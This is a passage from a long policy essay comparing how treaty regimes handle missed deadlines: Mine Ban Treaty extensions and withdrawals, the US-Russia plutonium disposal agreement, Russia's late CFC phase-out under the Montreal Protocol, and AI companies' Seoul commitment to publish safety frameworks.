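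Argentina also claims the islands, which Britain controls, and has its own deadline for clearing them. It has not accepted that clearance is complete, and in 2025 it requested a fourth extension, until March 2029. Of the thirteen extension requests that year, only Argentina's lacked a multi-year work plan. Its extensions protect its claim to sovereignty and have little to do with demining. Deminers did destroy three more anti-personnel mines near a beach on the islands in November 2023, but they found no others when they searched the area for weeks afterwards.

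### Are extensions too easy to obtain?

The treaty's own supporters make this complaint. The ICBL's *Clear mines* states that extensions were meant for exceptional cases, such as continuing conflict or very heavy contamination, but that members have granted an "alarmingly large number". It suggests that several states would not have needed an extension if they had started earlier or worked more efficiently. Britain is a good example.

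Some states with little mined land left have repeatedly sought more time. Niger has only 0.18 square kilometres left to clear, but it received a fifth extension in 2024 and released no land that year. It blamed shortages of money, equipment and staff, as well as armed groups that use improvised bombs. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has less than half a square kilometre left and asked for a fifth extension in 2025. Of the 32 states with deadlines in October 2025, the ICBL judged only four to be on target. Members also missed their political goal of a mine-free world by 2025.

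States' own forecasts have often been poor, as Russia's were for its chemical weapons. Zimbabwe said in early 2023 that it would finish clearing its mines by December 2025. By June 2024 it called that date "unattainable", and in March 2025 it asked for five more years.

Defenders of the system can reply that each request makes a state explain itself and commit to a new plan. Every state that applied in 2025 except Argentina supplied a multiyear plan with a budget. Eritrea's case also gives this argument some support. Eritrea let its deadline lapse in 2020 but obtained an extension and rejoined the process in 2023. It received three more years in 2024 and must submit a detailed plan by March 2027.

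This reply is only partly convincing. By October 2025, Eritrea had told members nothing about its progress, and Cyprus, Nigeria and Palestine reported no figures for land released in 2024. The ICBL also found that all the 2025 requests lacked detail about funding, such as how much money the state had already secured, and an approved plan is of limited use without funding.

Members also have little reason to refuse an extension. A refusal would put the state in breach without getting any mines cleared, and many of the states that vote will need extensions themselves. But an extension lets members ask for targets and compare the next request with the last plan. They know how much land Cambodia intends to release each year until 2030, but not when Greece will destroy its last mine.

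Almost all members with stockpiles have destroyed them, while only about half of those with mined land have finished clearing it. This difference doesn't show that a strict deadline works better, because mines are much easier to destroy in a depot than to find in a forest or a war zone.

### Tighter rules for cluster munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions covers weapons that scatter many small bombs, some of which fail to explode and then act much like mines. Negotiators adopted it six months before the members of the Mine Ban Treaty decided their first extension requests. The new convention kept the idea of extensions but allowed more time to destroy stockpiles and shorter extensions for clearing land.

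| Duty | First deadline | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy stored mines | 4 years | None |
| Clear mined land | 10 years | Up to 10 years each, renewable |
| Destroy stored cluster munitions | 8 years | Up to 4 years, with more in exceptional circumstances |
| Clear land of cluster munition remnants | 10 years | Up to 5 years each, renewable |

A state must submit its request at least nine months before the meeting that will consider it. A request about land must state how much was contaminated at the start, how much the state has cleared and how much remains. A state may not ask for more years than it strictly needs. The convention explicitly allows members to grant less time than a state requests and to propose benchmarks, or intermediate targets. Members have since adopted guidelines for requests and a standard method for analysing them, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions'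 *Extension requests to be considered at the 13th Meeting of States Parties*.

The rule for stockpiles seems to have worked. Bulgaria and Peru both obtained extensions and finished in 2023. They missed their original deadlines but were not in open violation, whereas Greece and Ukraine are in open violation of the Mine Ban Treaty.

The results for clearance are less encouraging. MAG (2026), a demining charity, reports an expert assessment that no member was on track to finish by the convention's review conference in September 2026, and that nine could finish by 2031 if they had enough money. This is weak evidence against the shorter extensions, because many states had legal deadlines after the conference. But it suggests that better rules for requests cannot make up for a lack of funds.

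### The withdrawals of 2025 and Ukraine's suspension

Five states left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, the first members to do so, but not because of its deadlines. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland announced similar plans two weeks later. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, unless the state is then at war. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026. Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February.

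None of the five had overdue stockpile destruction or a clearance deadline to meet. They objected to the ban itself, so more time would not have kept them in the treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland indicated that they would start producing mines again. The military case for leaving was not settled. Latvia's armed forces had advised against it in January 2024, and Estonia's commander said that December that there was no current need to withdraw. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined, and the treaty now has 162 members, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

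Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and under its draft law the suspension would last until the war ends. It cited the doctrine of fundamental change of circumstances, as Russia had over its flank limits. Ukraine argued that it had joined the treaty relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

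The ICBL rejects this argument. The treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", allows no reservations and clearly covers wartime, so war is not an unforeseen change. The ICBL goes too far when it adds that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the doctrine during armed conflict, because that article only leaves open how the outbreak of war affects treaties. But its main objection is strong, because a ban on a weapon would mean little if states could suspend it whenever they needed the weapon. Canada and the United Nations also hold that the treaty does not permit suspension, while Ukraine still maintained in December 2026 that it had suspended the treaty, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports.

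Ukraine suspended the treaty because of Russia's invasion, and it already had until December 2033 to clear its land. If it had met its 2010 deadline for destroying its stockpile, it would have had no old mines when Russia invaded. The stockpile offered little military advantage when the deadline passed, but it could become valuable once war began. It is unclear how many of those mines survive or remain usable. Ukraine has also obtained mines from the United States, which announced two transfers in late 2024. UN News (2025) reports signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, on an uncertain scale.

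## Plutonium disposal: an agreement that did not survive

Unlike the states that left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, Russia blamed another party for being late, among other complaints, when it abandoned the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. Russia and the United States had signed the agreement in 2000, and each had promised to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programme. The combined 68 tonnes would be enough for about 17,000 nuclear weapons, according to *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016). The American programme fell decades behind, and the U.S. government then chose a cheaper method that the agreement did not allow without Russia's consent. Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and formally ended it in 2025.

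### Targets without a final date

Podvig (2016) explains in *Can the US-Russia Plutonium Disposition Agreement Be Saved?* that engineers can blend highly enriched uranium down until it is useless for weapons, but no equally simple process works for plutonium. In 1994 the U.S. National Academy of Sciences suggested making weapons plutonium as difficult to recover as the plutonium in spent fuel from ordinary power stations. One way is to turn it into mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium oxides, and use it in a reactor. Another is immobilisation, or mixing the plutonium with highly radioactive waste.

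The original U.S.-Russian text, *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America*, allowed both methods. Each side was to "seek" to start operating its plants by 31 December 2007 and then dispose of at least 2 tonnes a year. But neither had to build anything until the two governments had arranged foreign funding for the Russian programme. A party that missed a milestone had to explain why, and they then had to agree on a new schedule in writing.

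Both sides missed the 2007 target by a wide margin. Disputes over money and law delayed the Russian programme, and the United States did not start building its fuel plant until 2007. In 2010 the two governments amended the agreement to let Russia burn its plutonium in fast-neutron reactors, which suited its plans for nuclear power, and to commit the United States entirely to MOX fuel.

The State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010) lowered the minimum disposal rate to 1.3 tonnes a year. It "targeted" 2016 for opening the American fuel plant and 2018 for both countries to start using plutonium fuel in reactors. It set no date for finishing, and at the minimum rate, 34 tonnes would take about 26 years. Disposal was binding, but the dates were much less strict than those in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

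The amendment also dropped the rule that the two sides must agree on a new schedule after a missed milestone. A late party could now push back its own target dates without the other's permission, even by many years, as long as it gave its reasons within 90 days. But it still needed the other side's written agreement to use any method other than burning the plutonium in a reactor, even if another method would let it finish sooner.

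### The fuel plant in South Carolina

The American programme depended on one plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. In 2002 the government told Congress that the plant would cost $1 billion. By July 2005 the estimate was $3.5 billion, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Status of the Mixed Oxide Fuel Fabrication Facility* (2005). The later estimates in the table come from GAO's *MOX Fuel Fabrication Facility* (2017), a briefing by Congress's auditors.

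| Estimate | Construction cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, 2007 | $4.8 billion | September 2016 |
| Contractor, 2012 | $7.7 billion | 2019 |
| Energy Department, August 2016 | $17.2 billion | 2048 |

Under the last of these schedules, the plant would have made fuel until 2063. ENR's *Halted MOX Plant Prompts Project Management Scrutiny* reports that federal auditors blamed inexperienced project management for much of the trouble. ExchangeMonitor quotes the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, as saying that Russia built its own fuel plant in two and a half years for little more than $200 million. Podvig describes the Russian programme as on schedule, but its new BN-800 reactor joined the electricity grid in 2015, about two years after its construction was due to finish.

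In 2017 the contractor said the American plant was 74 per cent complete, while the Energy Department said it was about 30 per cent complete. Both figures counted the same $4.9 billion of finished work. The contractor divided this by a budget based on its 2012 estimate, which GAO had found unreliable, while the department used its own much higher estimate from 2016. A treaty partner that receives only a percentage cannot judge a late party's progress, because the percentage depends on the estimate of total cost.

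In April 2013 the Energy Department proposed slowing construction of the plant and began looking for alternatives. In early 2016 the Obama administration proposed to stop building it. Congress, led by members from South Carolina, kept paying for the plant until the department cancelled it in October 2018.

### A cheaper method and Russia's right to refuse

The administration wanted to dilute the plutonium instead. Workers would mix it with an inert material, whose composition is secret, and bury it at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. Podvig reports that this would be three to four times cheaper than the MOX route. The Energy Department also expected to start decades sooner.

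The United States needed Russia's consent to change its plutonium disposal method, which it had not needed when Congress changed the method for destroying chemical weapons at two sites. American officials hoped Russia would agree because the United States had accepted Russia's switch to fast reactors in 2010. In 2015 an expert group advising the energy secretary thought this precedent gave the government a reasonable negotiating position. *Russia Suspends Bilateral Agreement with United States Disposal of Weapons-Grade Plutonium* (2017) records that the group also warned that the decision would be "as much political as technical".

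Yet the United States never made a formal request before Russia suspended the agreement. In April 2016 a State Department spokesperson said the government would not need to renegotiate. Podvig thinks this was true only in the sense that the two sides would not have to start from scratch. According to Reif, Russia was waiting to see whether Congress would insist on finishing the fuel plant. In Congress, meanwhile, supporters of the plant argued that the United States had to keep building it because Russia would probably reject any alternative.

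The consent rule also gave Russia an incentive to refuse. Podvig points out that by saying no, Russia could help the plant's supporters keep the United States spending billions on a project of little use. It could also claim to be in the right, since the United States was trying to change the terms halfway through.

### Can diluted plutonium be recovered?

President Vladimir Putin made the dispute public in April 2016. He said the United States could dig up the diluted plutonium, process it and use it in weapons again. Rosatom argued that chemical mixing is always reversible and that only a change in the plutonium's isotopes is permanent. The agreement defines weapon-grade plutonium as having no more than one part of the isotope plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239. Time in a reactor raises this ratio, but dilution does not change it.

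Lyman and von Hippel (2016), in *Dealing with Russia's Concerns about the Isotopics of Disposed Plutonium*, reply that the objection has little technical merit. Plutonium from Russia's BN-800 reactor may not be weapon-grade, but it would still work in a weapon. A 1997 Energy Department assessment concluded that the United States and Russia could build reliable modern weapons from such material. Russia also intends to extract the plutonium from its used fuel eventually, although it promised to wait until it had burned all 34 tonnes.

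They also propose a way to meet Russia's demand without the fuel plant. Before burying its 34 tonnes, the United States could blend them with about 7 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium, which would push the mixture past the agreement's threshold for weapon-grade material. Japan owned a suitable stock that was stranded in Britain and might have paid the United States to take it.

The Energy Department answered that recovering the buried plutonium would be prohibitively difficult and expensive. That is convincing for terrorists but less so for the American government, which would control the site. Podvig notes that the National Academy of Sciences rejected such methods in the 1990s because they seemed to do too little to stop the country that owned the material from recovering it. But he also finds it hard to imagine why anyone would mine a repository when so much other plutonium is available.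 The United States had about 90 tonnes of plutonium and had declared 61.5 tonnes of it surplus. It had no plausible need for the material in dispute, so delay gave it no more military advantage than in the chemical weapons case.

Russia therefore had a strong procedural case despite its weak technical one. The agreement gave it the right to refuse any new method, so it did not have to prove that dilution was unsafe.

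### Suspension and termination

On 3 October 2016 Putin suspended the agreement by decree. He gave two main grounds: a threat to strategic stability from "unfriendly actions" by the United States, and the United States' inability to carry out its disposal obligations. He also declared that Russia was not using the plutonium for weapons or any other military purpose. These statements appear in the translation in *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation* (2016), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts.

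Russia's parliament then passed a law listing what the United States would have to do before cooperation could resume:

- reduce its military infrastructure in the countries that had joined NATO since September 2000
- repeal the Magnitsky Act of 2012 and a 2014 law supporting Ukraine
- lift its sanctions on Russia and pay compensation for the damage they had caused
- provide a clear plan for disposing of the plutonium irreversibly

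Only the last of these concerned plutonium, and no American government was likely to accept the others for the sake of this agreement.

Russia's right to suspend the agreement is doubtful. The agreement seems to have no withdrawal mechanism, according to IPFM's *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement* (2016). It let Russia suspend its work if the United States cut off promised financial aid, but Putin did not give that as a reason. Russia instead cited a fundamental change of circumstances, as it had over its flank limits in Europe. That doctrine fits badly here, because sanctions and NATO's expansion did not change what Russia had to do with its plutonium.

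A claim of material breach would have fit the complaint about American conduct better, but it also had problems in 2016. The agreement's dates were only targets, and the United States had proposed a new disposal method, but Congress was still funding the old one. In April 2018 the State Department concluded that neither country had violated the agreement, although both had missed the target of starting disposal that year, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia, U.S. Have Not Violated Plutonium Disposal Agreement, State Dept. Says* (2018). The department was judging its own government, but the agreement's text supports its conclusion about the dates. Burying the 34 tonnes without Russia's written consent would have been much harder to defend.

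Putin signed a law ending Russia's participation on 27 October 2025. Interfax's *Putin signs law on Russia's withdrawal from plutonium disposition agreement with U.S* (2025) quotes an official note saying that the United States had met none of the 2016 conditions. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that the agreement never legally entered into force because Russia did not publish its ratification law, whereas Interfax reports that the agreement took effect in July 2011. This made little difference to how the two governments behaved, since the agreement applied provisionally from signature and Russia thought it necessary to renounce it.

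According to IPFM, Putin's 2016 declaration on military use appears to remain in force, though its legal status is unclear. The United States has changed its plan again. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced advanced negotiations with industry about turning surplus plutonium into reactor fuel. Three months later, campaigners demanded a public environmental review of a plan to give private companies 19.7 tonnes of the plutonium (South Carolina Environmental Law Project, *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*, 2026). The government has returned to planning to use plutonium as fuel, but it no longer has an agreement under which Russia could check the results.

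### The missed schedule or the wider quarrel

There is good evidence that the American programme's troubles mattered to Russia. Putin complained about the new disposal method six months before the suspension. A Russian Foreign Ministry official told the United Nations that the United States was plainly unable and unwilling to meet its obligations "on time and in full". IPFM judges that the suspension resulted largely from the dispute over the method. Nine years after the suspension, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov still listed the attempt to change the method without Russian consent among the reasons for leaving, according to TASS's *Russia's obligations under plutonium agreement with US no longer acceptable*.

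But Russia was also abandoning other nuclear cooperation. In the same month, it suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research and a 2010 agreement on converting six Russian research reactors. Its Foreign Ministry justified both steps as retaliation for sanctions over Ukraine, not as a response to a missed deadline. Russia had already cut most cooperation on securing nuclear materials and stayed away from the 2016 nuclear security summit. Putin announced the plutonium decision hours before the United States broke off talks on the Syrian war.

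The agreement's history also suggests that lateness was not enough to end it. Both countries missed the 2007 target, and they responded by negotiating easier terms. By October 2016 the American delay was far worse, but the 2018 target for starting disposal had not yet arrived. The biggest change was in the relationship between the two countries. Russia also had one less practical reason to stay, because it no longer needed American money for its programme.

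The most likely explanation is that Russia wanted to leave because relations had broken down, and that the American change of method gave it a respectable reason. The missed dates mattered mainly because they and the rising cost led the United States to seek a new method. With better relations, the two countries might well have agreed on a second amendment. If the American plant had opened on time, Russia would have lost its best argument for leaving, but it would probably still have wanted to retaliate for sanctions.

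### What the agreement lacked

The agreement had only two members, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once Russia stopped cooperating on plutonium, there was no third party to hold it to its commitments or to mediate.

The two governments had a joint commission, which had to meet within 21 days if either asked. But it decided by consensus, so each side had a veto. The commission could not have adopted an interim arrangement over Russia's objection, whereas members of the chemical weapons treaty could outvote Iran in 2011.

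Verification did not build confidence either, because inspectors could not examine the plutonium until it reached a fuel plant, and the American plant never opened. The two sides had also postponed working out detailed inspection procedures. Podvig urged the United States to offer the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, access to all 34 tonnes and to the burial process. The two countries and the agency had already solved most of the technical problems. Such an offer might have answered the charge that the Americans could secretly recover the material, but Russia suspended the agreement less than six months after Podvig's proposal.

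The hardest gap to fill was the lack of a way to approve a new method without the other government's consent. The two governments could have let an independent technical body decide whether a replacement was as good as the original, but they would have needed a common definition of "as good". According to Podvig, the Americans had accepted reactor fuel because spent fuel provides a radiation barrier, and the Russians had accepted it because burning plutonium changes its isotopes. Reactor fuel provided both results, so the governments never had to settle which one mattered. Dilution provided neither, and an independent panel would have had no agreed standard by which to judge it.

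## The ozone treaty: Russia misses the 1996 phase-out

The plutonium agreement let each government veto any solution to the other's delay. The members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had set up a non-compliance procedure before a major state fell behind, which makes the treaty a useful comparison with arms control. The 1987 protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in spray cans and refrigerators and the halons used in fire extinguishers. Russia had to stop producing and using CFCs by 1 January 1996 but took about five years longer. In the meantime, the other members restricted its exports, supported foreign funding for the phase-out and openly recorded its non-compliance.

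### How the procedure works

The members adopted the procedure in 1992, after a trial version. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, describes three ways to start a case. Another party can raise a concern, the treaty's secretariat can do so, or a state can report that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. An Implementation Committee of ten parties then examines the case and looks for an "amicable solution". The committee can only make recommendations. The Meeting of the Parties, to which all members belong, takes the decision and has three kinds of measure to choose from:

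- assistance, such as money, technology, training and help with collecting data
- a formal caution
- suspension of specific rights and privileges under the treaty, such as rights to trade or to receive funds

The treaty had no rule for extending a single state's deadline. The members could change the dates for everyone through "adjustments", which bind all members without ratification, but they had used this power to bring dates forward. In January 1992, Russia ratified the treaty's London Amendment, which had a final phase-out date of 2000. That November, the members moved the date to 1996 by consensus.

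### Russia asks for more time

Russia first warned the other members in October 1994. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement that they might not meet their obligations. Later that month the head of the Russian government asked for four more years, according to the World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999), though Werksman says the request was for up to five. Russia had not formally invoked the procedure, but the committee treated its statement as a self-report, and Russia attended the meetings that followed.

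Russia had met its obligations up to then, though mainly because its industry had collapsed. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had joined the treaty, and that the Soviet collapse was *force majeure* or a fundamental change of circumstances. Both arguments were weak, because Russia itself had ratified the London Amendment within a month of the Soviet collapse. Werksman concludes that Russia made these arguments to win sympathy, not to escape the treaty.

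Russia had a better complaint about unequal treatment. Developing countries had later deadlines and received money from the treaty's Multilateral Fund, while Russia was supposed to pay into it. By some calculations, Russia's income per person was lower than that of Brazil, which could receive aid. But Russia already owed the fund more than $54 million. It was also lobbying to join the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, while seeking to be treated as a poor country on ozone.

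### A decision over Russia's objection

The committee could not agree with Russia on monitoring and trade, so it sent its recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties without Russia's full consent. In December 1995 the members adopted them largely unchanged. Russia objected and demanded a vote. The secretariat replied that when only one party objected, the practice was to adopt the decision by consensus and record the dissent. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one" and found only one earlier use of it, on a technical matter. The members overrode the state that was late, whereas the only state to object in the 2011 chemical weapons vote was not itself late.

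The text, published as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, set conditions in three areas:

- **Exports:** Russia could sell the chemicals to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics, but had to prevent buyers from reselling them outside the group.
- **Data:** It had to report every year on its progress and its trade. It also promised details of its phase-out plan and of how it would enforce the rules.
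- **Money:** The members recommended international aid, but payments would depend on Russia settling any problems with the committee.

The decision contained no new deadline. The existing one was still a few weeks away, so the members could only say that they expected non-compliance in 1996. They confirmed the non-compliance a year later in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VIII/25*.

The export condition was also unclear because it allowed sales to Russia's neighbours without expressly forbidding other sales. Werksman doubts that it legally imposed a ban. Developing countries that competed with Russia for sales had wanted stricter terms. Russia accused the members of choosing the harshest measure before trying milder ones, but then introduced export controls. From July 1996 it exported only to developing countries and CIS members, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision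 IX/31*.

### Aid in instalments

Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects. In 1996 the GEF approved up to $60 million in three instalments for a project run by the World Bank. The money was mainly for factories that used CFCs to make aerosols and refrigerators. Before approving the second instalment, the GEF's council asked for the Implementation Committee's opinion. It then made payment conditional on Russia answering the committee's questions satisfactorily. This gave the committee, which had no money of its own, influence over whether Russia received the funding.

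The GEF project did not at first cover the companies that produced the chemicals. As long as CFCs were cheap and available, their users had little reason to switch. In October 1998, ten governments meeting in Moscow pledged $19 million to close the plants, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*. A GEF contribution would bring the total to $27 million, of which $24.7 million would compensate seven producers.

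The World Bank's terms made it hard for the companies to take the money and keep producing. The Russian government first had to ban production by law, and it would have to repay the money if anyone in Russia started producing again. The companies would receive 30 per cent once all seven had signed agreements, and the other 70 per cent only after independent experts had verified that all seven had closed permanently. One company could therefore hold up the final payment to the other six, so each had an interest in the others' progress.

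The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26* of 1998 then linked the treaty to this plan. It recorded Russia's commitment to end production of CFCs and halons by 1 June 2000, with limits on consumption in 1999. The members would treat Russia like "a Party in good standing" and support further aid as long as it kept to the timetable. They formally cautioned that they would consider trade measures if it did not.

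This was an accommodation, because Russia was still in non-compliance while it followed the new timetable, and the members openly said so. The ozone case offers some evidence that treaty members can record a powerful state's failure without driving it out. It may have helped that the members already had a procedure and did not have to invent one for Russia.

### Production rises before the plants close

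Russian production fell steeply for eight years and then more than doubled over the next two. The table combines figures from the World Bank's 1999 document with later ones from its *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). The second column weights each chemical by the harm it does to the ozone layer.

| Year | Production (tonnes) | Production (weighted tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 118,000 | – |
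| 1992 | 66,515 | 74,513 |
| 1995 | 44,865 | – |
| 1996 | 18,150 | – |
| 1997 | 15,181 | – |
| 1998 | 12,464 | 14,196 |
| 1999 | – | 18,778 |
| 2000 | – | 28,975 |

Stockpiling probably explains much of the late rise. Russia's quotas for 1999 let companies make 10,430 tonnes to store and sell after the closure, on top of 6,998 tonnes for current domestic use. Existing refrigerators would still need servicing, so some reserve made sense. The compensation plan may also have encouraged production, because officials proposed to divide the money among the companies partly according to their current output.

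Russia missed its new dates too. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* records that Russia exceeded the agreed limits for production and consumption in 1999 and 2000. Russia stopped producing CFCs on 20 December 2000, more than six months after the promised date. The treaty's members had threatened trade measures for such a failure but imposed none. By the time they adopted this decision in 2001, Russia had stopped producing and trading the main controlled chemicals, so a penalty would have achieved little.

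The seven plants had closed permanently by the middle of 2001. The World Bank announced payments of $17.3 million to the companies, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. This was the final 70 per cent of the planned compensation. Russia returned to compliance in 2001. The following year, the members concluded in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35* that Russia's 2001 data confirmed a complete phase-out of the CFCs, halons and other chemicals covered by the London Amendment.

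The World Bank's completion report describes Russia as one year late because it counts from the London Amendment's date of 2000, but Russia missed the binding date of 1996 by five years. The report also names Altaivitaminy, a maker of medical aerosols, as an exception to the complete phase-out. The company had accepted new equipment paid for by the GEF but was still using CFCs in 2004. The Bank's project team thought Russia should have to return at least part of the grant.

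### Did the money solve the problem?

Aid cannot explain most of the fall in production. Output dropped by 62 per cent between 1990 and 1995, before the GEF approved its project. It fell by another 60 per cent in 1996, two years before the first factory in the project stopped using CFCs. By May 1999 the project had eliminated about 2,500 tonnes of annual use, while Russian consumption had fallen by more than 60,000 tonnes since 1990. The World Bank itself attributed the decline mainly to falling industrial output and the closure of uncompetitive factories.

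Russia's production quotas did not cause the early fall either. In 1996 they allowed 53,930 tonnes, about three times what the companies made.

But production that fell because of a slump could have recovered. The seven producers still had the capacity to make about 140,000 tonnes a year, and their output in 2000 showed that they could use more of it when they had a reason to. The closure payments removed that capacity, and their clearest achievement was to make the end of production permanent. Russia had planned since 1995 to end production in 2000 and might have done so without the payments, but it had missed earlier dates, and the donors required a legal ban and outside verification.

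It is less certain that aid made Russia finish sooner. In 1995 the head of an expert group advising the treaty's members predicted a delay of up to four years if Russia received no financial help. Russia did receive help, and the delay was about five years. The group also thought that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out by driving companies that depended on CFCs out of business, which would eliminate thousands of jobs. The World Bank later judged that few of the major users it financed would have survived without the project. It was assessing its own work, but the claim is plausible because most of the companies lacked modern equipment and had little money to buy it.

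Trade restrictions had a smaller direct effect. Russia could still sell to its neighbours and, in practice, to developing countries. It exported about a quarter of its production in 1997 and 8 per cent in 1998, so most of the output was for domestic use. The treaty's rules on trade with countries outside it were probably a stronger influence. If Russia had left, it would have lost legal access to many export markets and faced bans on products containing CFCs. This helps explain why it asked for more time instead of withdrawing.

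Both the management and enforcement views find some support here, because Russia needed help and the donors could withhold much of it until the plants closed. The GEF and the other donors together spent about $71 million, a tiny fraction of the projected cost of destroying the American chemical weapons. Russian companies added about $24 million, but the government made no direct financial contribution. It also left about $7.7 million of GEF money unused, largely because of delays at its natural resources ministry.

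### Smaller neighbours and a later breach

The members handled Ukraine's expected lateness at the same 1995 meeting, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/19*. The GEF also paid for projects in Ukraine, Belarus, Bulgaria and Poland, the four states that had joined Russia's statement. By the World Bank's comparison, which leaves out the closure of Russia's production plants, these smaller states received more money than Russia did for each kilogram of ozone-depleting chemicals eliminated.

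| State | GEF cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Russia | $4.94 |
| Poland | $7.17 |
| Belarus | $9.84 |
| Ukraine | $14.10 |
| Bulgaria | $26.64 |

These figures give no sign that Russia used its size to get unusually generous aid. They also do not show that the GEF favoured smaller states, because large factories usually cost less to convert per kilogram.

Russia's size mattered more in the decision on exports. Russia was the main supplier to at least 20 countries in the region, and the treaty's advisers warned that a total ban would hurt these customers and encourage smuggling. The members therefore had to limit Russian exports without suddenly cutting off states that were trying to comply.

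A later Russian breach brought a milder response. In 2009 Russia exported 70.2 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, less harmful substitutes for CFCs, to a state that had not accepted the treaty's rules on them. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIII/27* recorded the non-compliance but required no further action, because Russia had already introduced measures to prevent another breach.

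## AI companies: the Seoul and White House deadlines

The Montreal Protocol has a committee that examines states that miss deadlines, and a meeting of members that can act on its advice. AI companies have also made promises with deadlines, but no comparable body holds them to those promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, later twenty, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In December 2026, six American companies accepted deadlines for hiring outside auditors and setting internal standards. Both commitments are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no treaty.

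### What a safety framework had to contain

The companies made their first promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Most of them were frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable AI models. Each had to publish a document on the severe risks of such models, covering:

- the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable unless it reduced them
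- how it would choose and apply safeguards to keep the risks below those thresholds
- what it would do if a model reached a threshold anyway

The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds, so two frameworks could both satisfy the commitments while allowing models with very different levels of risk.

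The companies also promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except about information that was dangerous or commercially sensitive. A company could change its approach as the science developed if it gave its reasons in public. The commitments had no similar rule for lateness and no procedure for requesting more time. Nobody was responsible for judging whether a company had published on time or whether its document was good enough.

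### Who met the Paris date

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, the list included frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies. The table groups all twenty by when they published.

| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Published in mid-2024 | Magic, Naver |
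| Published around the time of the Paris summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Draft in February 2025, finished version in August 2025 | xAI |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed, so they had to do little to meet the deadline. Downs and colleagues made the same point about arms control treaties that froze forces at existing levels. The six companies that published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit are better evidence that the deadline had some effect. They had gone about nine months without one, then all published within weeks of each other. Some of them may have planned to publish anyway, but the summit probably determined the timing.

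xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft ready for Paris. The draft applied to future models that were not yet in development, and xAI said it would release a revised version within three months. That date, 10 May 2025, passed without a revised version or a public explanation. The finished framework appeared on 20 August, more than six months after the summit. In July, between the missed date and the finished framework, xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time. A finished framework might not have changed that release, but nothing in the Seoul commitments made xAI wait for one.

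The six companies with no framework were ten months late by December 2025. They include all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, and the leading French developer, Mistral, even though France hosted the summit by which the frameworks were due. Inability is an unlikely explanation, since writing a policy requires no destruction plant or foreign aid. Inflection has a better excuse than most, because it no longer builds frontier models and so has little to put in a framework. Its founders and most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, two months before it signed.

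The cases of IBM and Samsung show why someone needs to decide what counts as a framework. IBM summarised the AI governance it already had, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists both companies separately from those with a framework and those without. That seems fair, but it is one nonprofit's judgement, and neither company has to accept it. METR also warns that it does not endorse the substance of the documents it lists. Four of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, have changed since they were first published, so a company that met the deadline in 2025 may since have changed what it promised.

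The late companies suffered no visible penalty. xAI was among them, and the White House still accepted its signature on a new set of safety promises in September 2026. Governments had announced the earlier commitments, but it was mostly outside groups such as METR that recorded who had kept them.

### How sixteen companies scored on earlier promises

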